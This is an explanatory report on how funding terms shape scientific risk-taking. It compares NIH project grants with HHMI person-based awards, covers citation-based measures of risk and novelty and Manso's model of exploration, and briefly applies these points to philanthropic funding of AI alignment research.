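# How Funding Structure Affects Scientific Risk-Taking: HHMI, the NIH and Philanthropic Funding of AI Alignment Research

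## Project grants, awards to people and the pressure to publish

The structure of research funding is the terms on which a funder supports scientists, including what the money is for, how long it lasts, and what a scientist must show to get more. These terms may affect which problems scientists choose, and especially how willing they are to try something that could well fail. Most of the evidence comes from biomedical research in the United States, where two large funders have for decades supported scientists in the same fields on very different terms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, mostly gives project grants, which fund a specific piece of work after other scientists have judged the proposal for it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, gives person-based awards, which fund selected scientists and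 let them decide what to work on. Funders of research on AI safety, a much younger field with considerable philanthropic funding, have to choose between the same kinds of terms.

### Capecchi's third project

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on work he had already done. The third was gene targeting in mammalian cells, which meant putting an altered copy of a gene into a cell so that the cell's own machinery for recombining DNA would exchange it for the original. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the main economic study of HHMI's programme, the reviewers unanimously opposed this project because they thought there was a vanishingly small chance that the new DNA would ever find its matching sequence. The NIH funded the application anyway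 but strongly advised him to drop gene targeting. Capecchi nevertheless put almost all his effort into it.

Capecchi had better grounds for his idea than the reviewers acknowledged. In *Gene Targeting*, he traces it to experiments in which he injected many copies of a DNA segment into a cell's nucleus and found them joined head to tail. His laboratory showed that the cell had recombined them, so it had the machinery he needed, and that machinery worked efficiently. Nobody yet knew whether it would also work between injected DNA and a chromosome, and he chose an experimental set-up that could detect even very rare successes. By 1984 he had found them and applied again. The new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

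Accounts differ on whose money Capecchi spent. He writes that the NIH soundly rejected that part of the application, and the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* says he diverted funds from his other projects. The University of Utah says the NIH funded all of the projects. These accounts are consistent if the NIH made one award for the whole application and its advice was not binding.

A project grant in principle ties the scientist to the work in the proposal, but in practice the funder has much more control when a panel reviews the proposal and the renewal request than in the years between. Capecchi could therefore choose his experiments, but he risked losing his funding if they failed. He had four years to produce strong data, and the Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* quotes him as saying that otherwise "our NIH funding would have come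 to an abrupt end". In a recollection at the Lasker Foundation, he also credits his employer, the University of Utah, with allowing long-term projects, including gene targeting, that he could not have pursued at Harvard.

Grants can also support work other than the project they were awarded for. Azoulay and colleagues observe that panels want so much preliminary evidence that many scientists submit research that is already quite developed. A grant for half-finished work presumably leaves some room to start on the next idea.

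The Capecchi story shows that a bold scientist could get round a panel. It doesn't show how many others took the panel's advice, or ignored it and lost their laboratories, because scientists in those groups don't write Nobel recollections. Azoulay and colleagues concede that the heroic case might be atypical if incentives matter.

### The life of an R01

The R01 is the usual NIH grant for a project that a scientist has devised. The application lays out the planned experiments, often well into the future, and a study section, which is an NIH panel of scientists, reviews it. Panels don't discuss every application, and NIH (2026) reports a "discussion rate" for early-stage investigators. The panel's score goes to the part of the NIH that would fund the project. The National Cancer Institute, for instance, has set a payline, a cut-off rank above which applications normally get money, and then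 paid standard R01s 17% less than the recommended or requested sum. For 2025, the institute rescinded its interim payline and set no official one, according to its *Number of RPG Awards*.

When the grant runs out, the scientist applies again in competition with everyone else, with nothing to fall back on if the application fails. The NIH classes scientists as "at-risk investigators" if they have held a substantial award and will have no NIH funding the following year unless they win another competition. Successive renewals can still support a scientist for a whole career, though the scientist can never count on this in advance. One of Capecchi's R01 grants has a project period of December 1976 to August 2021, according to a copy of the NIH record at AI Analytics (*Targeting of Genes in the Mammalian Genome*).

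Competition for NIH grants has become much harder in the last two years. The Good Science Project's *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* defines the success rate as the number of competing applications funded in a year divided by the number reviewed. For R01s and equivalent grants, this rate fell from 21.6% in 2023 to 18.7% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). In 2025 the NIH received 42,022 applications and made 5,471 awards. Part of the cause is probably forward funding, in which the NIH pays for several years of a grant out of one year's budget, leaving less for new ones. The 13% pools first applications with renewals, so it doesn't measure an established laboratory's chance of keeping its grant.

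The average R01-equivalent award in 2025 was $664,005. The NIH spent $20.8 billion on these grants, enough for about 31,000 awards of that size, far more than the 5,471 that were new or renewed. The average therefore includes grants already under way and mostly reflects a single year of funding.

R01 terms were different in the period the HHMI research covers. Azoulay and colleagues treat three years as the typical R01 cycle and say that grants usually lasted three to five years in 2007. The average R01 that year provided $225,000 a year in direct costs, which excludes universities' overheads and is not comparable with today's figure.

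### The life of an HHMI appointment

HHMI employs its investigators. They keep their posts and laboratories at their home universities, but HHMI pays their salaries and research budgets for a seven-year term, which it can renew indefinitely. Candidates must have held their first independent faculty position for at least seven years, so the programme is for scientists with established research records. In 2024 HHMI took 26 of almost 1,000 applicants and promised each about $11 million over the term, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. An advisory panel of scientists and HHMI's scientific leadership chose them, according to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*. HHMI now runs the competition every five years. UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions* lists the next one as opening in September 2027.

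HHMI applicants propose broad directions rather than listing experiments as they would for the NIH. In UC Davis Health's *HHMI Workshop Summarized Q and A*, which deals mostly with HHMI's programme for younger scientists, panellists tell applicants to describe two or three directions, each about as large as one R01, and to write as though the money were already unrestricted. DORA, a campaign to reform how institutions assess research, reports that applicants' five most significant recent articles, which they choose themselves, are a major component of both selection and renewal.

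Near the end of a term, a panel assesses the investigator and HHMI's scientific leadership decides on renewal, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* (last reviewed in October 2025), an investigator who fails the review keeps full salary and the same laboratory budget for two more years. An investigator who has passed two reviews may skip the next one and ask for a final phase-out of up to five years.

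Azoulay and colleagues studied the investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, when its terms were less generous. Universities nominated candidates for a small number of slots. First appointments lasted three, five or seven years depending on academic rank, and 70% of the group received five. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. It later gave all investigators five-year terms, then extended these to seven years in 2018, as Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* reported.

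The difference in nominal length was therefore modest in the 1990s, when most HHMI investigators were appointed for five years and an R01 lasted three to five. The phase-down widened the difference. An investigator with a five-year appointment and a two-year phase-down could expect seven years of money even if the first review went badly, while an R01 holder could expect money only for the length of the grant. Today the total for an HHMI investigator would be nine years.

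### Six differences at once

The table shows the current terms, except for the entries on feedback and on the leniency of HHMI's first review, which are based on what Azoulay and colleagues found for the earlier period.

| Feature | NIH R01 | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | A described project | A scientist, who may change direction |
| Funding horizon | A few years, then open competition | Seven years, then a review |
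| Treatment of early failure | Money stops if renewal fails | Lenient first review; two further years of money after a failed one |
| Feedback | Written critiques of uneven quality, and little between reviews | Advice from eminent reviewers; regular meetings with other investigators |
| Amount of money | $664,005 on average in 2025, mostly one year's money | About $11 million over seven years, salary included |
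| Prestige | An ordinary part of running a laboratory | A rare honour |

Montanari (2024), in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*, counted 22 HHMI investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, while 20 institutions had just one. A title so unevenly distributed among universities may bring its holder better students and more attentive readers, however long the term is.

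HHMI investigators get all six features together, and Azoulay and colleagues call their subject a "bundle of incentive practices". This limits what we can learn from comparing the two programmes. Even if HHMI appointment does lead to more highly cited work, as their estimates suggest, a funder who wants the same result still does not know whether to lengthen its grants, soften its first review or pay more. Finding out would require varying one feature while keeping the others constant.

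### Publish or perish

Both funders consider publications when deciding whether to renew funding, as do universities when they hire and promote scientists. This dependence of jobs and grants on a steady flow of papers is commonly called "publish or perish". *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes publication as the currency of academic science, which raises the chances of employment, funding, promotion and tenure. According to *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance*, the number of first-author papers predicts academic success better than anything else, including the standing of the journals. The same article notes that over thirty years the number of American faculty posts hardly changed while the number of new PhDs rose dramatically. The pressure also starts early. The median age of scientists winning a first R01-equivalent grant is about 42, according to NIH (2026). By then,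 they have spent years in appointments that depended largely on papers.

The need to publish can discourage scientists from taking on risky projects, even those that would produce more papers on average. Suppose a laboratory needs three papers to win its renewal. A safe project will produce four, while a risky one has a 20% chance of producing thirty and otherwise produces none. The risky project produces six papers on average, but it has an 80% chance of closing the laboratory. Real laboratories reduce this danger by running several projects at once, but each project that may end without a paper still takes up time that the scientist will have to account for.

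Reviewers do not simply excuse a lack of results because, as Gross and Bergstrom (2024) point out in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a project failed because it was bold or because the researchers did too little work. Rewarding results encourages researchers to work hard but also discourages them from taking risks.

The pressure to publish discourages projects that may produce nothing publishable, but it doesn't penalize new ideas as such. Novel, positive and tidy results are easier to publish than replications or null results. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a model by Munafò and Higginson in which researchers acting to advance their careers spend most of their effort on small studies that seek novel findings and have only a 10–40% chance of detecting a real effect.

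HHMI investigators still face some pressure to publish. Those in the 1990s group published an average of 29 articles in the five years after appointment and submitted five of them for review. The five-article rule removes the reward for volume, but investigators still need five strong articles.

### A field without agreed methods

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Their work includes developing new training methods, studying what happens inside neural networks, and building mathematical theories of how agents choose. They disagree about which of these approaches can succeed, so a reviewer who rejects a proposal may be as confident and as mistaken as Capecchi's reviewers were in 1980. Much of the field's funding from outside the AI companies is philanthropic, and the largest philanthropic donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called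 Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A philanthropic funder can offer terms similar to HHMI's, with no study section and no count of papers. But when there are few funders, a researcher whose approach they doubt has few other places to apply.

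## What makes research risky, and how risk is measured

Scientific risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, not danger. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) use the word in roughly this sense in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, a study of NIH grant renewals, though they acknowledge that researchers have never agreed on a definition. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) note in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that a failed project seldom harms anyone. Usually it just leaves the field about where it was. They liken the money and time spent on research to the price of a lottery ticket, which the buyer pays whether or not the ticket wins.

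### Four ways to fail

Azoulay and Greenblatt, drawing on Franzoni and Stephan, list four kinds of risk. Nature may not work as the scientist hopes. The team may be unable to carry out the experiments. A rival may publish the answer first, known as being scooped. Finally, the work may succeed but other scientists may dismiss it, so that it does nothing for the scientist's career.

Capecchi's reviewers didn't believe that injected DNA would find its matching sequence. The effort to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s was risky for other reasons. Cohen and Boyer had already worked out the basic techniques of gene splicing, so few people thought the idea was unsound. But the teams still had to sequence genes, get cells to produce the protein and make it fold properly, and Genentech was racing a group at the University of California, San Francisco. In early cancer immunotherapy,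 which tries to turn the patient's immune system against a tumour, it seemed very hard to attack cancer cells and spare normal tissue, but there was probably less competition. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged nineteenth-century doctors to wash their hands, ran little technical risk, but he risked his career because his observations contradicted the medical opinion of his day.

The definition is hard to apply to Semmelweis's project, which was safe if success means finding out something true but very risky if it means changing what doctors do. Franzoni and Stephan avoid this problem by asking separately what a project could find, how likely it is to find it, and how much the finding would be worth. On their scheme, a rival makes a discovery less valuable rather than less likely, because a second report of the same thing adds little. Anyone designing a grant needs to know which kind of risk a project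 carries. A longer award gives a laboratory time to fix a method that doesn't work yet, and it protects a scientist whose results take years to catch on. It can't make a hypothesis true, but it can keep the laboratory open if the hypothesis turns out to be false.

An important and ambitious project is not necessarily risky. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, the available techniques were enough to guarantee that researchers would eventually sequence the three billion base pairs of human DNA, according to Franzoni and Stephan. The uncertainty was over whether they could finish within 15 years, and they had a working draft in ten. In financial markets, prices adjust until riskier assets offer higher returns on average. Science has no such mechanism, so a project can be safe and valuable, or risky with little to gain. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that riskier projects generally lead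 to more important results when they succeed, but acknowledge there is little evidence for this.

### Old ideas can be risky and new ones safe

Novelty is how far a project's topic, or its combination of ideas, lies from earlier work. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) point out in *The geography of novel and atypical research* that a paper's novelty is fixed when its authors produce it, whereas its impact depends on how other scientists later respond to it. Risk is different from both, though a famous breakthrough often involves all three.

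Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the discovery that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, causes stomach ulcers as an example of new work that was fairly safe. Doctors had blamed stress and acid for decades when Marshall and Warren proposed this in 1984, and many of their peers were sceptical. But the hypothesis was easy to test, so the scientific risk was small. The two men identified the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. Franzoni and Stephan give clearer examples, such as large statistical analyses of galaxies, which are bound to produce findings, though nobody can be sure beforehand how much they will matter.

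Research can be risky without being new. Franzoni (2023) notes in *Funding risky research* that many lines of research are risky because so many attempts have already failed. James Allison's work on cancer immunotherapy became risky in a similar way. In 1995 he understood that a molecule called CTLA-4 restrains the immune system's T cells, and that blocking it might let them attack tumours. Over the next decade other immunotherapies did badly. An influential NIH review in 2004 found that cancer vaccines had very limited efficacy, and several antibodies meant to stimulate the immune system had serious side effects. Pharmaceutical companies lost interest. Allison kept working on the same idea with a small biotechnology company, and in 2011 US regulators approved the resulting drug, ipilimumab. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Because he stayed with one idea, a measure that equates risk with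 changing topics would have classed his work as cautious.

A funder can therefore reward novelty without tolerating much risk. Scientists build careers on originality and funding agencies have a mandate to support new ideas, so both have reason to favour projects that look innovative but will almost certainly work. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, riskier grants are renewed less often and more novel grants are renewed more often, which suggests that risk and novelty are different.

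### Inferring risk from published papers

Nobody records the odds of success a scientist gave a project, so researchers infer its risk from the papers it produced. One approach is to look for hits and flops, as Azoulay and colleagues did with HHMI investigators. If a project was risky, some of its papers should have done very well and others very badly. Azoulay and Greenblatt measure this spread by ranking each paper from a grant by its citations, adjusted for its age, and taking the gap between the highest and lowest percentiles.

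This measure leaves out the worst failures, because a scientist with nothing to report usually publishes nothing, so a poorly cited paper serves as a proxy for a failed experiment. The gap also widens by chance as the number of papers grows. If citation percentiles were purely random, the average gap would be 33 points for a grant with two papers and 78 points for a grant with eight. Azoulay and Greenblatt also report results that account for the number of papers, which should reduce this problem.

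The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith proposed in 2017, depends on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work it was built on. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *j* the number that cite both it and its references, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The index is then

(*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the original together with its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the original alone. If *i* is 60, *j* is 25 and *k* is 15, the index is (60 − 25) / 100, or 0.35. Most papers that cite this original do not cite its references, which suggests that it partly replaced them.

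The index doesn't account for scale, so a paper with ten times as many citations of each kind would also score 0.35. A more serious problem is that disruption is a form of success. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes it as involving novelty with a transformative impact. A scientist who tries to overturn a theory and fails has taken as large a risk as one who succeeds, but the resulting papers, if there are any, won't score highly.

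Other measures use subject headings. Professional indexers label each biomedical paper with about 12 headings from a vocabulary of more than 29,000, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Twelve headings make 66 pairs, and researchers treat each pair as a combination of ideas. To measure how far scientists have moved from their past work, Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate the share of pairs in a grant's papers that did not occur in the same scientist's papers over the previous five years. This accounts for how risk depends on who does the work, since a technique that is routine in one laboratory may be risky in another. But the measure counts a move into a safe, well-explored topic as risky and doesn't count persistence like Allison's.

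Azoulay and Greenblatt also use the pairs to measure distance from the field. They calculate the share of pairs that appear in none of the abstracts of other grants funded through the same NIH institute and study section in the same year, which average 99 abstracts. A scientist working far from everyone else may have trouble getting peers to accept the results but is presumably less likely to be beaten to them by rivals, so the measure combines a higher risk of one kind with a lower risk of another. Few scientists may work on a topic because others have good reasons to avoid it.

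Researchers often use novelty as a proxy for risk, and one way to measure novelty is by the age of a paper's keywords or ideas. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes how Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) find the year in which a paper's main idea first appeared in the literature. Recent ideas are a reasonable sign that a scientist is working near the frontier, but they are also likely to be common in a fashionable field, where following the crowd may be the cautious choice.

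Another way is to look at which journals a paper cites together. A paper that cites a journal of fluid mechanics and a journal of bird behaviour probably combines ideas that few people have combined. The best-known measure of this kind is from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, by Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013). For every pair of journals in a paper's references, they compare the number of times scientists cite the two together to the number expected by chance. As Ke and colleagues explain, the median of these scores gives the paper's conventionality, and the score at the tenth percentile, among its more unusual pairs, gives its novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) instead look for pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, and allow for how difficult each combination was to make. However, journals are a rough guide to ideas, and a reference list is little help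 in judging whether the project could have failed.

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) look for new words and phrases in titles and abstracts. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, this method picks out papers that won Nobel Prizes better than traditional citation-based measures do. This is good evidence that the method detects new ideas that succeeded, but not that it detects risk.

### How unusual work has fared

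These measures are more useful for tracking what happens to unusual papers after publication. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the papers with first-time journal combinations in Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's study were cited more on average than other papers, but their citation counts also varied more. They were more likely to become highly cited and more likely to attract few citations or none. They took longer to become highly cited, drew citations from a broader set of disciplines, and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, a measure based on a journal's recent citations. A panel deciding on a renewal after three or four years would therefore tend to underrate them.

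Uzzi and colleagues studied 17.9 million papers across all scientific fields and found that those with the highest impact mostly combined earlier work in exceptionally conventional ways but also included some unusual combinations. Such papers were twice as likely to be highly cited. Ke and colleagues reproduced the relationship in another database, with almost 38 million papers. This conclusion is more moderate than that of Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, but the two are compatible, since a paper can have one unprecedented pair of journals in an otherwise ordinary reference list.

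Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of scientists' new research falls steeply the further they move from their earlier work, a result Franzoni and Veugelers also summarise. This "pivot penalty" seems to have grown over time. Lost expertise and reputation probably don't fully explain it, because *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty even among applicants to PhD programmes, who have little of either to lose. Applicants who switched discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact, so there was no sign that a few great successes made up for the failures.

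None of these studies assigned scientists to novel or conventional projects at random. Novel projects that produced no paper are missing from the citation averages, so the true return on novelty is probably lower than the measured return. For pivots, the true return could be higher than measured if some scientists change direction because their old line of work has stopped producing results.

### Whose risk it is

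A project can be a good bet for a funder but a bad one for the scientist who carries it out. Suppose a risky project has a 2% chance of a result worth 60 and otherwise produces nothing, while a safe project always produces a result worth 1. The risky project is better on average, with an expected value of 1.2. A funder who supports 100 independent risky projects has a 13% chance of seeing no success (0.98^100), while a scientist who has time for only five has a 90% chance. The scientist would therefore be sensible to choose safe projects, even though the odds on each project are the same for both of them.

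Even with 100 risky projects, the funder needs at least two successes to do better than with 100 safe ones, and will get fewer than two about 40% of the time. With 5,471 projects, the number of R01-equivalent awards the NIH made in 2025, the chance of doing worse than with safe projects is about 4%. These figures assume that the projects fail for separate reasons. If 100 projects rest on the same assumption, they can all fail together if it is mistaken, so funding many of them does little to reduce the risk.

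The funder may also gain more from a failure than the scientist does. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that failed experiments often make later research more productive, but the people who ran them may struggle to capture the benefit. Scientists therefore have reason to remove as much risk as they can before applying. They often do this with money from an earlier grant, so scientists without a grant can't prepare in the same way. Franzoni and Stephan recall the saying "no crystal, no grant" among applicants to an NIH programme on protein structures, who had to show that they already had the crystal they planned to study.

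### Judging a project beforehand

Funders choose projects before there are any results, but nearly all of these measures are calculated from results. Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate a grant's risk from the papers of its first funding period and assume that the work proposed for the next period is about as risky. They call this an inherent limitation of their method. A few researchers have applied keyword measures to proposals, but those measures concern novelty. Franzoni and Veugelers think a proposal's features can at best identify research with a greater chance of a breakthrough, because a breakthrough is defined by its outcome.

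Franzoni and Stephan suggest that reviewers score the value of a project's intended result from 0 to 100 and estimate its probability, which is the chance that the result is possible in nature multiplied by the chance that the method works. A result worth 90, with chances of 50% for nature and 40% for the method, would score 18. A result worth 15 that is 95% certain would score about 14. A reviewer giving a single overall mark might well have preferred the safer project. Reviewers would also score any important side discovery that the work might produce in the same way. The published formula also adds a term for the case in which both results occur. This appears to be a mistake, because two certain results would score twice their combined value. In 2023, they wrote that nobody had yet used the approach in peer review.

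For some projects, even the best-informed reviewer could only guess at the odds. IceCube is a telescope in the ice at the South Pole that detects neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost undisturbed. Its original plan assumed that the ice would be clear enough at a depth of about 500 metres, but the clear ice was about 1,000 metres deeper. The team placed an early instrument too high, then realised that it was a very sensitive detector of supernovae. A reviewer in the late 1980s could hardly have put useful odds on either event. If that reviewer had guessed 20%, the score would have looked as reliable as a 20% given to a familiar method that had worked in a fifth of past attempts.

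Franzoni and Stephan propose funding a small first stage to replace the guess with an estimate. The US National Science Foundation did something similar in 1988, when it gave the IceCube researchers $50,000, without requiring external review, to find out how clear the ice was.

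## Why long horizons and tolerance for early failure should encourage exploration

The IceCube team's $50,000 paid for information about the ice that would help the researchers plan the telescope, whatever they found. A scientist who tries an untested method also gains information, because even a failure helps in deciding what to do next. The longer the scientist can keep working afterwards, the more that information is worth. Manso (2011) built an economic model around this idea in *Motivating Innovation*, and Azoulay and colleagues used it to explain why HHMI's terms should lead to bolder research than the NIH's. Manso was thinking mainly of company managers, but his model applies to anyone who must choose between using a method known to work (exploitation) and trying one that may not (exploration).

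### A known method and an untested one

The model has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The known method succeeds with probability *p*₁, which everyone knows, so using it teaches nobody anything. The new method succeeds with probability *p*₂, which nobody knows. At first people expect it to do worse than the known method, but one success would convince them that it is better:

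E[*p*₂] < *p*₁ < E[*p*₂ | success]

Here E[*p*₂] is the expected value of *p*₂ before anyone has tried the new method, and the term on the right is its expected value after one success. A scientist who exploits uses the known method in both periods. A scientist who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds, and otherwise goes back to the known method.

A simplified example (not Manso's own) shows how this works over two periods. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, while the new method works either always or never, with a 35% chance that it always works. Exploiting the known method in both periods gives 1.0 expected successes. Exploring the new one gives 0.35 in the first period. In the second, the scientist keeps the new method if it worked and otherwise returns to the known one, which gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675. The total is 1.025, so exploring is slightly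 better.

Now suppose the funder ends support after a failure in the first period. The explorer has a 35% chance of two successes and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected total of 0.70. The exploiter expects 0.5 successes in the first period and has a 50% chance of reaching the second, which adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The scientist therefore chooses to exploit, even though the methods themselves haven't changed.

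Without the threat of termination, exploring is worthwhile if the new method has more than a 33% chance of working. With the threat, it needs more than 37.5%, so the funder loses only the ideas whose chances fall between the two. The gap is small partly because the known method often fails too, so a scientist who sticks with it also risks termination. If the known method succeeded 90% of the time, and the scientist had five periods but lost all support after any failure, the thresholds would be 64% without termination and 74% with it. The example also counts only successes, so a scientist who dreads closing the laboratory would want better odds than these before exploring.

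### More time to use the answer

The length of funding makes a bigger difference. Suppose support lasts for *T* periods whatever happens, and the known method succeeds with probability *p*. If the new method works, the explorer has *T* successes. If it doesn't, the explorer loses one period and then expects (*T* − 1)*p* successes from the known method. Exploiting gives *Tp*. Exploring therefore pays when the chance that the new method works exceeds

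*p* / (*T* − (*T* − 1)*p*)

The table gives this threshold for *p* = 0.5. The last column is for a slower method that produces nothing in the first period, even if it is sound, and does not show whether it works until the second.

| Periods of funding | Chance needed if the answer comes after one period | Chance needed if it comes after two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Never worthwhile |
| 2 | 33% | 100% |
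| 5 | 17% | 40% |
| 10 | 9% | 20% |

Manso likewise argues that with more periods, people should be willing to give up more at the start, because they can use what they learn for longer. He adds that a team should explore more than someone working alone, since every member benefits when one of them finds a better method. A funder supporting a whole field may therefore want its scientists to explore more than their own careers would justify.

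A period in this model is the time it takes to find out whether a method works, which in biology can be years. Capecchi needed about four years to get strong evidence for gene targeting. For a project like his, a seven-year HHMI term covers less than two periods, and the full nine years with the phase-out cover only slightly more than two. Allison's drug won approval 16 years after he had the idea. Long awards probably help most when a project gives a clear early sign of whether it is working, and scientists with slower projects still depend on lenient renewals.

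### What the funder has to promise

In Manso's full model, the funder sees only the scientist's successes and failures, not which method the scientist uses or even whether the scientist is working. Doing no work is a third option, which takes no effort and has the lowest chance of success. The funder decides in advance what to pay after each sequence of successes and failures. For a scientist, payment could mean renewal, a bigger budget or promotion. Manso works out the cheapest set of payments that leads the scientist to explore.

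The funder should pay nothing extra for success in the first period. In the example, the known method is more likely than the new one to produce an early success (50% versus 35%), so rewarding early success encourages caution. In the second period the explorer is more likely to succeed (67.5% versus 50%), so rewarding late success encourages exploration. Under Manso's contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, even though each has succeeded once.

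Sometimes the funder should even pay for early failure, depending partly on which outcome is better evidence that the scientist explored. In the example, an explorer is 1.3 times as likely as an exploiter to fail at first (65% against 50%) and 1.4 times as likely to succeed twice in a row (35% against 25%). Two successes are the better evidence, so rewarding them is cheaper. For a more radical idea, early failure may be the better evidence, and the funder may have to pay for it. Because a scientist can also fail by doing nothing, the funder would then also need to offer a large reward for later success.

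The scientist has to trust the funder to keep these promises. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can encourage exploitation as well as a long contract, but is always worse at encouraging exploration. A funder limited to short contracts must base the reward for the first period on that period's results alone. Rewarding success then encourages the scientist to use the known method, while rewarding failure encourages them not to work. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts can give the scientist sufficient reason to try it.

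In this model, whether the funder should tolerate failure depends on whether the scientist is more tempted to idle or to stick with the known method. The threat of termination discourages idleness but makes the known method more attractive. If idleness is the main temptation, the funder should end support more readily than the scientist's future prospects alone would justify. If playing safe is the main temptation, the funder should commit to continuing support after a failure, even when it would then do better to stop. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of such a commitment.

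Explorers also need timely feedback so they can drop a new method if it fails. In the example, a scientist who never learned the first result would have to use the same method twice, and could expect only 0.70 successes in total from the new one. Someone repeating a known method doesn't face that decision, and Manso finds that the funder does best to give that person no feedback until the end.

### Freedom to change direction

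The scientist in Manso's model can switch methods at any time, but a project grant may not allow this. In an appendix to their HHMI study, Azoulay and colleagues extend the model to compare project grants with person-based awards. A project grant ties the scientist to one project for both periods, while a person-based award lets the scientist change projects after the first. Both provide money for the full two periods, so the comparison separates the effect of this freedom from the effect of job security.

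In the example, a scientist who must stay with the new method expects 0.70 successes, against 1.0 from the known one, and so would never choose the new one. A scientist who can return to the known method after a failure expects 1.025, so the option to switch is worth 0.325 successes. Azoulay and colleagues prove that anyone who would explore under a project grant would also explore under a person-based award, while some scientists would explore only under a person-based award. A scientist who finds the new project more enjoyable, or less work, may choose it even without the option to switch.

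The appendix probably overstates the advantage of person-based awards, because an R01 holds scientists to their proposed projects less strictly than the model's project grant does, as Capecchi's case shows.

### Whether promises are believed

A funder can say that it tolerates failure without convincing anyone. Manso describes how Bank of America tested new services in 25 branches and gave the team running the tests a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the tests failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%, but a higher target would probably not have been more convincing.

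Public funders may find it harder to convince researchers that they will tolerate early failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt observe that the committees and officials who award public money answer to politicians and may feel pressure to show steady success. Researchers can trust a written entitlement, such as HHMI's two-year phase-down of funding, more easily than general encouragement to be bold.

### Whether scientists respond

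For funding terms to encourage exploration, scientists also have to care about them. In a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a programme of quick awards for Covid-19 research, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if grant agencies' demands did not constrain them, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt. The changes they described included more ambitious projects and tests of hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. These answers are hypothetical, and scientists may overestimate their willingness to take risks.

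For *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso ran a laboratory experiment in which they paid some participants a fixed wage, some according to performance throughout, and some under a scheme that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. The last group explored more than either of the others and was more likely to discover a new business strategy. The comparison with fixed wages is especially useful because the economist Bengt Holmström had argued in 1989 that innovation calls for weak incentives, since its results are such a noisy measure of performance. A fixed wage tolerates failure completely, yet it led to less exploration than the scheme that also rewarded late success. However, a laboratory task is much shorter than a research career, and nobody's livelihood depends on it.

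Scientists also want things that a funder doesn't control. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes priority, reputation and curiosity as stronger motives than salary or prizes. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) finds that scientists pass up most opportunities for high-risk, high-impact work but still take more risk than they would if they only wanted to maximise citations. If so, some scientists will explore even when funding terms discourage it, and better terms will change scientists' behaviour less than the model predicts.

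Funding terms could affect how much risk a field takes even if no scientist responded to them. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which laboratories that win more credit have more influence on how later laboratories work. Risky laboratories succeed less often, so cautious habits can spread without anyone deciding to be cautious. In the simulations, the community was more likely to evolve towards risk-taking when risky successes brought larger rewards.

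### Working hard and taking risks

A funder that tolerates failure may also end up tolerating low effort. In Gross and Bergstrom's 2024 model, each scientist chooses how much risk to take and how much effort to put into a single study. More risk raises both the chance of an unpublishable result and the average value of publishable results. More effort improves the odds of a good result but is burdensome to the scientist. The scientific community decides how much to reward results of different value, but it can't observe effort or risk. Scientists in the model don't mind scientific risk in itself, but they dislike risking their livelihoods.

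Rewarding results discourages risk-taking, so the rewards that scientists in this model would choose for themselves lead to safer research than is best for scientific progress. A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could fix this by offering very large rewards for major ones, but scientists would be worse off because their livelihoods would be less secure.

Two of Gross and Bergstrom's assumptions rule out most of Manso's solution. Each scientist attempts only one study, so the community can't use later results to reinterpret an early failure. Rewards also can't fall as the value of a result rises, so a failure can never earn more than a minor publication. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that limiting each scientist to one study is unrealistic and that allowing several would complicate the problem.

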